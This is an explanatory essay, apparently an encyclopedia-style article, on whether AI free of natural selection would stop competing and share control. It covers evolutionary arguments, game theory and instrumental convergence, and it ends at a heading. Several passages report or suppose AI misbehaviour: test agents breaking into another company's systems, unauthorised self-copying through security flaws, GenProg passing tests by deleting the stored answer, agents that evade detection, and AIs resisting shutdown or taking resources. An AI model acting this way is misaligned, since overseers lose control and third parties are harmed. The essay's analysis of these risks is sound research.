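# Would human-level AI end the incentive to compete and lead to cooperative control?

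## What does the argument say, and what does it assume?

For more than a decade, scientists and philosophers have disagreed about whether machines as capable as people would try to gain power over them. Some argue that humans fight over status, territory and wealth because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and that a machine designed by engineers has no such ancestry. Others go further and expect that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) would have no reason to compete with anyone. They expect intelligent machines to settle into cooperative control, in which several agents jointly decide how to use resources and power, and none dominates the rest. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a company or a piece of software.

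Laid out in order, the argument has four premises:

1. Human selfishness comes from natural selection.
2. AI systems did not undergo that selection.
3. AI systems therefore have no incentive to compete.
4. Without that incentive, capable agents will share control.

"Selfish" here has the evolutionary sense of promoting one's own survival or copying at the expense of others, with or without a conscious motive. A cuckoo chick that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest is selfish in this sense, though it presumably does so without planning.

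Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history. Premises 3 and 4 are inferences, and premise 3 does not follow from the first two as they stand. Even if selection made humans selfish, something else might make a machine selfish. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that selection is the only source of selfishness, or nearly the only one. Few people state this assumption. One who does co-wrote *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI. In a post with the same title, he writes that he had always assumed selection was the only way, or at least the most plausible way, to get selfishness.

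### Who has defended which premise

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun set out the first two premises in their 2019 Scientific American article, *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but does not supply the goal. Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, so in animals it comes with instincts for both. They argue that engineers can build intelligence without those instincts, and that it will serve whatever goals people set for it.

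Zador and LeCun take part of their evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone, yet both species are among the most intelligent animals. But the males of both species fight over access to females. They take this to mean that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The elephants are good evidence that an intelligent animal need not be domineering. They are weaker evidence for premise 1, because natural selection also produced the peaceful females, and because the males fight over something scarce.

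The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar case four years earlier, in reply to a question from the website Edge.org about thinking machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argued that tales of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence itself. He attributes despots and conquerors to natural selection acting on the brain circuits of one primate species, and finds it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, excerpted in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, states the evolutionary premise outright. Natural selection is "an inherently competitive process", so human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker says a designed system could just as easily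 resemble the shmoos of an old American comic strip, blobby creatures that use considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

The objection caught on, and the science writer Michael Shermer repeated it with approval in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). But it was never the consensus. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis answered the same Edge question in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) by predicting machines "hungry for power—both physical and computational". Neither of the main defenders has retreated. In September 2026, Pinker told the blogger Scott Alexander that he still finds most doom scenarios "preposterous" (*An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, 2026). In an interview a few days later, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

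None of these writers argues for premise 4. Zador and LeCun end with robots that "remain under our command", and they accept that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war on human orders. Pinker pictures "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI development to dog breeding and presents docile guardians that never resist being switched off as the outcome to hope for. All of them describe a hierarchy with people at the top, whereas in cooperative control no party has final authority.

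Other optimists come a little closer. Mo Gawdat, a popular writer on AI, expects superior intelligence to find an answer that "favours abundance and that is pro-life" (Pan Macmillan, *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*). But a benevolent AI could still rule without sharing control. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more relevant. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, whose goals do not match those of humans. The post argues that such a system would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, since species and human groups with conflicting goals have often reached a tolerable balance. Only one of those three outcomes involves cooperation, and two parties can cooperate, for example by trading, without making decisions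 together. Premise 4 therefore needs its own defence, which the case against an alpha-male AI does not supply.

### Motive, incentive and outcome

Much of the argument's appeal comes from confusing motives, incentives and outcomes, which can vary separately. A motive is what an agent wants. An incentive is what the agent's situation rewards, given what it wants. An outcome is what several agents bring about together, which may be something none of them wanted.

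Suppose Ana and Ben run separate delivery firms on the same shopping street. They are on good terms, but the street's only loading bay has room for one van, and every shop wants its goods before opening time. Ana's motive is to get her deliveries done. Because the bay goes to whoever arrives first, her incentive is to send her driver earlier than Ben's. Ben has the same motive and incentive. After a few weeks, the outcome is that both vans arrive before dawn, with both drivers on overtime and one waiting for the bay, even though neither Ana nor Ben wishes the other any harm.

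Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that such agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "leaky" enclosures that were supposed to contain them. He meant that better engineering would have prevented the break-in, and he may well be right. But if he is right about the agents, they committed a hostile act without a hostile motive. Even a true assurance about motives does not answer the other two questions.

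### The loading bay as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the distinction precise. The bay is scarce because the two firms together want more time in it than there is, so one firm's use leaves less for the other. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on a timetable that gives each half the available time. Every morning, each chooses whether to keep to it or to send a van early and hold the bay. The table gives the value of each result to the two owners, with Ana's number first.

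| | Ben keeps to the timetable | Ben sends a van early |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps to the timetable** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana sends a van early** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben keeps to the timetable, Ana gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by going early. If Ben goes early, she gets 0 by keeping to the timetable and 1 by going early. Ana does better by going early whatever Ben does, and the same reasoning holds for him, so both go early and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, going early) whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

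Both going early is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If Ana alone went back to the timetable, she would drop from 1 to 0. Both keeping to the timetable is not an equilibrium, because either owner could gain 2 by breaking it. Moving from 1 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from 5 for Ana and 0 for Ben to 3 each would not be one, because Ana, who already holds the bay unopposed, would lose 2 by sharing it.

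Players can compete over something scarce and still gain by cooperating, as Ana and Ben can with the loading bay. Minutes in the bay are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. But the owners care about their earnings, and the total in the table runs from 2 when both go early to 6 when both keep to the timetable. That makes the game positive-sum, meaning that some choices leave the players better off taken together.

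The table also shows how much goodwill would change the result. Suppose each owner counts the other's payoff as worth some fraction *w* of their own, with *w* at zero for indifference and negative for spite. If Ben keeps to the timetable, Ana values keeping to it at 3 + 3*w* and going early at 5, so she prefers to keep to it only when *w* is above two thirds. If Ben goes early, she values keeping to the timetable at 5*w* and going early at 1 + *w*, so she prefers to keep to it when *w* is above a quarter. When *w* is between a quarter and two thirds, each owner would keep to the timetable if the other went early, but would go early if the other kept to it.

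Evidence that machines lack an alpha-male psychology suggests that *w* is not negative, but the full dilemma exists even when *w* is zero. A shmoo would have a very high *w*, and perhaps engineers could build one, but they would still have to decide whom it cares about. If Ana hands her scheduling to an AI system that serves her faithfully and has no ambitions of its own, that system faces the same table she did, and on these numbers it will send the van early. The robot armies that Zador and LeCun imagine fighting under human command are a grimmer example of the same problem.

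### Human-level and superintelligent systems

The claim also changes with the AI's level of ability. A human-level system matches people at most tasks, while a superintelligence far exceeds them in nearly every domain.

A human-level AI has to live among others about as capable as it is. It depends on other people for chips and electricity, and its rivals, human and artificial, can refuse to deal with it. Pinker appeals to this dependence when he writes that an AGI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster processor but then needs factories, power plants and materials from all over the world to manufacture it. Such an AI has a practical reason to keep its partners content, whatever its goals. But it might also compete for the resources it depends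 on.

A superintelligence may not stay dependent, because it might design and run its own factories, or gain so large a lead that no one could stop it from taking what it needed. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking compared the gap to that between humans and ants, and thought such a system would probably give whoever held it "a decisive advantage over all other actors in the world". In the loading bay example, Ana would have a van that always gets there first, so she would lose by moving to "3 each". If a superintelligence shared control anyway, it would be for some reason other than need.

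LeCun accepts that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but he thinks humans will stay in charge. He says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that even when AI systems are better than people at solving problems, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs doctoral students. He notes one difference, which is that the purpose of training students is to make them autonomous.

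The argument from mutual dependence holds only while the dependence lasts, so the length of the human-level stage matters a good deal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be lethal if anyone builds it with current methods, think the stage would be brief. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best in about a year. Go is a closed game with fixed rules, so it is a loose guide to an economy. But AI progress has not stayed slow, as Pinker expected in 2015, when he called it "hype-defyingly slow" and thought there would be plenty of time for feedback. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points to an internal OpenAI model that has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous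 question about the equations of fluid flow, and sees no compelling argument that improvement will stop just short of human ability. This evidence does not bear on Pinker's point about motives, but it weakens the expectation that people will always have time to correct a machine that still needs them.

### Where the argument can fail

Premise 1 can't support the argument if selection often produces cooperation, or if something other than selection can produce selfishness. One objection to Premise 2 comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. According to Human Progress, he thinks competition among companies and militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection.

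The weak point in premise 3 is the step from "no drive to dominate" to "no incentive to compete". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that Pinker overlooks instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or staying in operation, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve its other goals. The premise could still hold if AI made resources so plentiful that there was nothing left to compete for.

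Premise 4 can fail in more ways than the others. Agents that don't want to compete might obey someone or keep apart, and never govern together. Agents that would all gain from a deal might be unable to trust one another to keep it. And a group of AI systems might share control among themselves and exclude humans.

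## Are AI systems free of the selection that made living things competitive?

AI systems have no ancestors that fought over food or mates, so premise 2 is correct about their past. But natural selection can begin in any population that meets a few conditions, and software that companies keep copying, altering and discarding may meet them. AI systems could then become selfish in the same way animals did, and much faster.

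### What natural selection requires

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation). Some must survive or multiply more than others because of those differences (differential fitness), and any process in which this happens is a selection pressure. Offspring must also resemble their parents, so that the advantage carries over to the next generation (heredity). None of these conditions requires genes, bodies or intentions, and Darwin thought that languages evolve in the same way.

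Selection can favor software that is hard to remove even if nobody wants that trait and the software has no desires. Suppose offices run 1,000 AI assistants, and ten of them (1%) are slightly harder to uninstall than the rest. Each month, an ordinary assistant leaves one successor on average, counting itself if it stays in use, and a harder-to-uninstall one leaves 1.1. After four years, the ten have become about 970 (10 × 1.1⁴⁸) and the ordinary assistants still number 990, so almost half of all the assistants are the harder-to-uninstall kind.

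Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three conditions. Variation comes from companies, armies and private users adapting their systems to different needs. Heredity comes from engineers building new systems by modifying old ones, and reusing designs and data that worked before even when they train a model from scratch. Differential fitness comes from customers adopting some systems and dropping others, and from competitors imitating whatever sells. Among web browsers, for example, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as its rival, Google's Chrome.

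Being useful helps an AI system spread, but so does seeming useful or being hard to switch off. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent never to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so on average it will earn more. Companies that prefer the law-abiding agent then lose ground to those that don't. He expects these effects to arrive quickly because software can go through many generations in one human generation.

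He uses "selfish" very broadly, to include an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, even if the system has no concept of a person. This fits the evolutionary sense of the word, but a payroll program could also count as selfish, which makes his conclusion easier to reach than it sounds. As evidence from the history of AI, he points out that developers gave up the explicit rules of early programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue for powerful systems that nobody fully understands. That shows competition reducing transparency, but opaque systems are not necessarily selfish.

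### Relatives, copies and outsiders

Selection also produces generosity. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, and worker ants spend their lives raising other ants' young. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained much of this in the 1960s with a simple inequality. A gene for helping others spreads when

*r* × *B* > *C*

where *C* is what the helper loses in offspring, *B* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share the gene beyond what chance would give any two members of the population. Full siblings have an *r* of one half. Giving up one offspring for a sibling therefore pays, in evolutionary terms, if the sibling gains more than two. For a first cousin, with an *r* of one eighth, the gain has to exceed eight.

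Hendrycks applies the rule to humans and AIs. A person and an AI share no lineage, so *r* is about zero, and no benefit to the person would outweigh even a small loss to the AI. (His text states the inequality the wrong way round, but this conclusion follows from the correct version.) He notes that people are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, yet treat cows badly. AI systems do share code and training with one another, so kin selection would tend to make them favour their own kind.

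For identical copies, *r* is 1 and the rule becomes *B* > *C*. Selection would then favour a copy that gives up anything another copy can put to better use, including its own existence. The nearest living parallel is an animal's body, where cells carry nearly the same genes and most leave reproduction to a few. A population of copies might be just as harmonious. But Hendrycks doubts that a selfish agent under attack would make exact clones, because a rival that found one weakness could defeat them all. The agent would do better to produce close variants, which would be less related to each other.

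Hamilton's rule also predicts only which dispositions would spread under selection, not how two copies of a model will behave when first deployed. If Ana and Ben, the owners of the two delivery firms, license the same scheduling model, the two copies are as closely related as possible. But each copy still works for the owner who licensed it, so the copies face the same dilemma as Ana and Ben. They might cooperate if each could work out that the other would reason identically, but they would do so because of that reasoning, not because of kinship.

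Unrelated animals can also help each other when they expect a return or want to earn a good reputation. Hendrycks expects both kinds of reciprocity to work among AI systems. Humans would benefit only while they had something to offer, and he compares a much more capable AI's interest in cooperating with people to people's interest in cooperating with ravens. Competition between groups can strengthen cooperation inside each group, but it worsens relations between them. Chimpanzees, for example, are kind to their own troop and vicious to others. If Hendrycks is right, selection might lead AI systems to share control with each other but not with humans.

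### Who controls the breeding

All of this assumes that no one guides the selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that this assumption is Hendrycks's mistake. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from that.

They first treat natural selection as a matter of degree. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how much success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than luck. Most animals are near the fully Darwinian end, but most computer viruses are not, because they copy themselves without varying. AI development is also some way from that end. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent merge, and a new design can differ from its predecessor by much more than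 a small mutation. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which results to keep.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. By this standard, dogs easily qualify, but house cats barely do, since most of them pick their own mates. For many generations, breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, which has made many breeds meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs just as they do for wolves, so we cannot tell from those conditions alone whether a population will become selfish. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI systems evolve, then quietly switching to a narrow one, blind selection, to predict how they will turn out.

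Hendrycks anticipates part of this argument in an appendix, where he says that the people doing the selecting are seldom free to choose. A company that selects its AI for caution may lose to one that selects for profit, so competition determines the choice, whoever approves it. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because passengers care about crashes, regulators investigate them and courts award damages. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that rival suppliers would skimp on precautions. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and because engineers cannot see clearly how it works. But they argue that for most of history breeders knew nothing of genetics and still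 guided selection, even if they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

Their reply shows that AI systems will not necessarily be selfish just because they evolve. The aviation example is less reassuring, because an unsafe plane kills the airline's own customers, whereas an aggressive AI agent may harm somebody else. Breeders select for obedience to the owner, not for consideration toward the owner's rivals. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about fighting dogs and military AI, which can be thoroughly domesticated and still very dangerous. Ana has no reason to get rid of a scheduling system that keeps winning her the loading bay. Domestication can therefore give an AI a strong incentive to compete, so it does little to support premise 3.

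They concede one major point to Hendrycks. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral", and many generations of this could produce exactly the creatures he fears.

### How close are AI systems to going feral?

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI might evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from the environment, and nobody sets the standard. The distinction is similar to that between domesticated and feral organisms. They believe AI research is drifting towards the ecosystem scenario, which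 is the dangerous one.

Software has evolved in an ecosystem before. In Tierra, an experiment that the ecologist Thomas Ray began around 1990, small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon appeared that used other programs' copying instructions instead of their own. Resistant hosts followed, and then parasites of the parasites. Ray did not design any of these. Tierra shows that selfishness in the evolutionary sense can arise in software with no animal past and no motives. But its programs were tiny, ran in a sealed environment, and could copy themselves from the start because Ray had written them that way.

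Breeding can also produce programs that pass a test without doing what the breeder wants. *The artificial life lesson*, a blog essay, recounts how researchers used GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving it, on a faulty sorting routine. The test checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a routine that passed by returning an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. Another test compared the output with a stored answer, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the answer, after which every program got full marks.

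Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), disputes the three scientists' main example of drift, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This research system keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model rewrite it, tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it is good enough. Since the agents work on their own code, each improvement can make the next one easier. Müller and his co-authors see this open-ended search as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, and the tests largely decide which agents have offspring. On the definitions that both sides accept, he is right, and the machine is a tool for breeding. However, its designers leave the variation to the machine, and GenProg showed that unplanned variation can exploit flaws in a test.

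The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence makes AI systems harder to control. People breed cows for milk and dogs for their coats, and neither trait helps the animal escape. Companies select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that such selection would make AI systems better at deceiving people and evading their control. It adds that an organism does not need to be intelligent to do harm, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has become vastly stronger over several decades but is no harder to switch off. However, a chess program can only move pieces on a board, while the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face could act on other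 people's computers, and in their case greater skill did make containment harder.

### Many breeders or an ecology?

AI systems have thousands of breeders rather than one. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone can copy and alter it. Müller and his co-authors, quoted by Boudry, say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but the platforms that use its model may select for whatever keeps people clicking, and criminals for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders. Most never coordinated, and many hardly knew they were breeding anything. He thinks such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will end up the same, let alone all selfish.

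Variety protects against convergence on traits that only some breeders want, but not against traits that are advantageous under nearly every breeder, such as being difficult to remove or good at winning contests for the owner. Owners can also control their own copies of a model without controlling the population. A dog breeder who finds a vicious strain can stop breeding from it, but nobody can recall a published model from every computer that holds it. Boudry is right that humans still do the selecting in such a world, but if they have no means of stopping a bad line, their choice offers much less of the safety that made domestication reassuring.

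*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), models a market in which no one is malicious but buyers cannot see inside the product. Each firm runs one machine on electricity it buys from people. The machine's software determines how its output is split between new machines and consumer goods. A machine of type *h* first makes *h* new machines, installs its own software on them, and uses its remaining capacity to make consumer goods. Every machine wears out after one round, so the efficient type has *h* = 1 and exactly replaces itself.

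Suppose a machine can make three units in all. The efficient type makes one machine and two units of consumer goods. A copying error then produces a type with *h* = 1.01, which makes 1.01 machines on average and 1.99 units of goods. Few customers would notice the difference, but if the new type gets the same electricity as the others, its numbers relative to theirs grow by 1% a generation, or about 21,000-fold after a thousand generations.

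The outcome depends on what buyers can see. If they can read each machine's software perfectly, prices can stop the invasion. Buyers pay nothing for the over-producing type, so its owners give it less electricity and it dies out. If buyers can see nothing, all machines sell at one price and the invaders spread. Ely and Szentes also consider buyers who see a noisy signal of how many machines the seller's machine produced, and find that even a very accurate signal doesn't stop the invasion. Smaller deviations are harder to detect, and as they shrink, the expected price penalty falls faster than the reproductive advantage, so small deviations always spread. The only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing, although people own all the electricity and could withhold it.

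This stark result depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that each machine installs its own software on its offspring. A manufacturer that loaded every machine from a checked master copy would stop errors from accumulating. The people in the model control the power supply but not the copying, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that control of reproduction is what matters. The model also shows how people can lose control of the copying without any machine rebelling, because letting machines build machines is cheaper than checking each one.

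### The exchange in July

In July, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's argument alongside *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). The three scientists say that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and that such tests may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They add that a deceptive system could gain leverage over people and use it to copy itself. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems exploited security flaws in their host computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but warn that the abilities could let evolution begin. Given the stakes, they want governments to regulate now.

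Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that caution also harms people, such as the children who went blind from vitamin A deficiency while opponents kept genetically modified rice off the market. He says judging by behaviour is not new, since dog breeders did it for millennia. He argues that deception in the biological sense requires something that benefits from it over generations. A moth whose wings mimic something else passes on the genes for the disguise, but a chatbot's future copies don't depend on whether it fooled anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive.

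That is a fair description of how companies train models. It is less accurate for models already in use, because users keep the ones that please them and companies build the next version from what users kept. A system that misled people about how useful it had been would benefit from this, though only through its successors. The experiments on self-copying matter more to the dispute, because they show that AI systems have at least one of the abilities that a feral population would need. Such a population would also need to last for many generations in the wild while securing its own electricity and computing power, and nobody in the exchange cites a case of this.

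A population of self-replicating AI would be difficult to get rid of, because any imperfect attempt would leave behind the systems best able to survive such attempts, as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre therefore wants people to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he thinks a release is bound to happen at some point. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won and which has not ended in disaster. A reader of Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs differ from wolves and still wag their tails, and that feral AI would likewise start out with the traits people had bred into it. It is unclear how long those traits would last, and Rana and Singh (2026) complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational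 risk thresholds* that regulators have no agreed way to measure when a system has become capable of evolving.

### Would competition reshape an AI's values?

People might breed AI systems with excellent values and then let them run companies, manage investments and design their own successors. The systems would then compete with one another, and some values are better than others for gathering resources. An AI that cares only about growth will tend to outgrow one that spends its income on preserving forests. Given enough time, AIs that care only about growth would own most of the world's wealth.

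A far-sighted AI can keep its values under this selection by waiting to act on them. If it cares about forests, it can see that spending on them now would make it fall behind its rivals, so it copies their strategy, grows as fast as they do, and buys the forests later. Competition would then select among strategies but not among values. This does not support premise 3, however, because while it waits, a gentle AI behaves exactly like a ruthless one.

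The answer also assumes that an AI can keep its values without slowing its growth. A growing AI has to create successors, send copies to places it cannot watch, and rewrite parts of itself. The forest-loving AI must check that each new version still loves forests. An AI that doesn't mind what its successors value can skip the checks. If checking reduces growth from 10% a year to 9%, and the two AIs start out equal, the careless one will be about 2.5 times as wealthy after a century and about 96 times as wealthy after five centuries. Its successors may not share its values, so selection favors whichever values are good at spreading, which may not be the ones it started with.

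Much depends on whether an AI has to solve the problem of preserving its values once or repeatedly. If it could solve the problem once, it would fall behind by a fixed proportion and then keep pace. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives some reasons for optimism. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI need not die. It can use error correction to keep a complex set of values intact, and if its goals drift, someone may be able to restore an earlier version. All this makes it easy to preserve the mind an AI already has. Competition, however, rewards replacing that mind with a better one. Checking that a very different and more capable successor shares one's values is much harder, and an AI would lose ground repeatedly if each new design needed its own check.

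Imitation also fails if rivals can detect it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an AGI whose goals are partly visible to others. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent values them, and the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. An agent normally protects its utility function, since an AGI that wants paperclips would end up with fewer of them if it switched to wanting thumbtacks. But suppose the AGI wants help from Alice and promises her a reward. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would leave it with fewer paperclips. Alice can see that, so she refuses. If the AGI visibly rewrites itself to hate breaking promises, Alice helps, and the AGI ends up with more paperclips than it would have otherwise.

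How much an AGI rewrites its goals depends on how powerful the agents around it are. If it is by far the most powerful, it has no need to please anyone and keeps its goals as they are. If it faces a few agents strong enough to matter, it makes some changes. In the hyper-competitive case, it is one of many AGIs of similar ability, and any that falls slightly behind is destroyed. Each gains a small advantage by replacing a little more of its original goal with goals that make its peers treat it better. An AGI that gives paperclips 5% of its concern and survives will make more of them than a pure paperclip maximiser that its rivals have destroyed. Miller and colleagues expect all the survivors to end up with almost the same utility function, whatever they started with.

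This argument rests on a story and informal reasoning rather than a worked-out model, and it requires that AGIs can read one another's goals at least in part. It is still a serious problem for the idea that clever agents can act competitively while keeping their underlying values intact. The surviving values need not be cruel, since they would include whatever makes an agent trustworthy to its peers, such as a strong dislike of breaking promises. But the process does not reward agents for being good to those too weak to help or hurt them.

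### What would end the pressure?

Assadi calls the result of unchecked competition an "evolutionary future", in which the world develops in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and the larger groups won the fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. No one could choose between the two ways of life for everybody.

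In his view, three things could prevent a repetition. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among many powers could do the same by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least the probability that none of them happens. If each has an even chance of happening when the earlier ones have failed, this minimum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. With a one in five chance for each, it rises to just over a half.

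The calculation depends on its assumption of strict competition, and Assadi himself mentions evidence that competition is not always so strict. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks makes them poorer and less healthy, yet they have not disappeared. He suspects that this slack is temporary. Modern societies are rich and technology changes quickly, so selection has had little time to eliminate wasteful habits, but neither condition is sure to last. A world government would not end all competition either, since its departments and AI systems could still compete for budgets and influence. Assadi also warns that trying to stop the process might create serious new risks.

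According to the original argument, AI systems would share control because they are free of selection. Two of Assadi's three remedies reverse this, because they use joint or central control to limit selection. On his analysis, AI systems would stay free of selection only if someone had already established control over the competition between them, or if defence had become strong enough to make that control unnecessary.

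## Would an AI with no survival instinct still compete for resources?

Even if people kept control of how AI systems reproduce and no system ever acquired an urge to survive, the systems could still have an incentive to compete, contrary to premise 3. Their owners would still give them tasks, and most tasks go better with more electricity, more computers and fewer interruptions. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same few things as means to those goals.

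### From a goal to a need for computers

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, describes a robot that cares only about winning chess games. It can't win games while it is switched off, so it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off. It wins more games with better hardware, so it will try to get some, and it has no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. Omohundro, a computer scientist, said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He calls tendencies such as resisting shutdown and seeking hardware "drives", and his later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

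In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) lists five aims that would help almost any intelligent agent achieve its other goals: staying in operation, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. He finds the word "drive" misleading for these aims, because an agent can pursue them without feeling any inner urge. Most adults, for example, feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of things they do care about.

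An AI whose only goal was to prove as many theorems as it could in a year would have a reason to acquire more computers, even if it had no fear of death and no wish to dominate anyone. If it had ten computers and proved one theorem a day with them, it would prove 365 in the year. If it instead spent the first 15 days only acquiring ten more computers, it could prove two theorems a day for the remaining 350 days, or 700 in all.

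An interest in survival then follows from the goal. If the owners switch the system off after day 100, it will have proved only 170 theorems, so staying on would let it prove 530 more. But suppose the goal is for the theorems to be proved by any system, and an identical program is ready to take over the same computers. Switching off the first system would then lose no theorems, but the extra computers would add as many as before. An agent can therefore be indifferent to its own survival and still want more resources. Bostrom similarly argues that software that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy, but has good reason to make sure that later copies keep its goal.

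This leads to competition once somebody else needs the same computers. If the extra ten belong to a hospital, the system has to rent them, persuade the hospital to give them up or steal them, and if its only goal is to prove theorems, it has reason to choose whichever method lets it prove the most. Bostrom warns that agents facing rivals of similar power may lose more by expanding than they gain. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that an AI with only some chance of defeating humanity also has less motive to try, because it must weigh a risky fight against what it could get by cooperating. Instrumental convergence predicts that the system will want the computers, but not that it will steal them.

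The calculation also assumes that the system consistently pursues a single goal. Omohundro expects advanced systems to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel between the three cities forever, paying for each trip. Bostrom replies that an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistency loses little by keeping it.

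### What the power-seeking theorems prove

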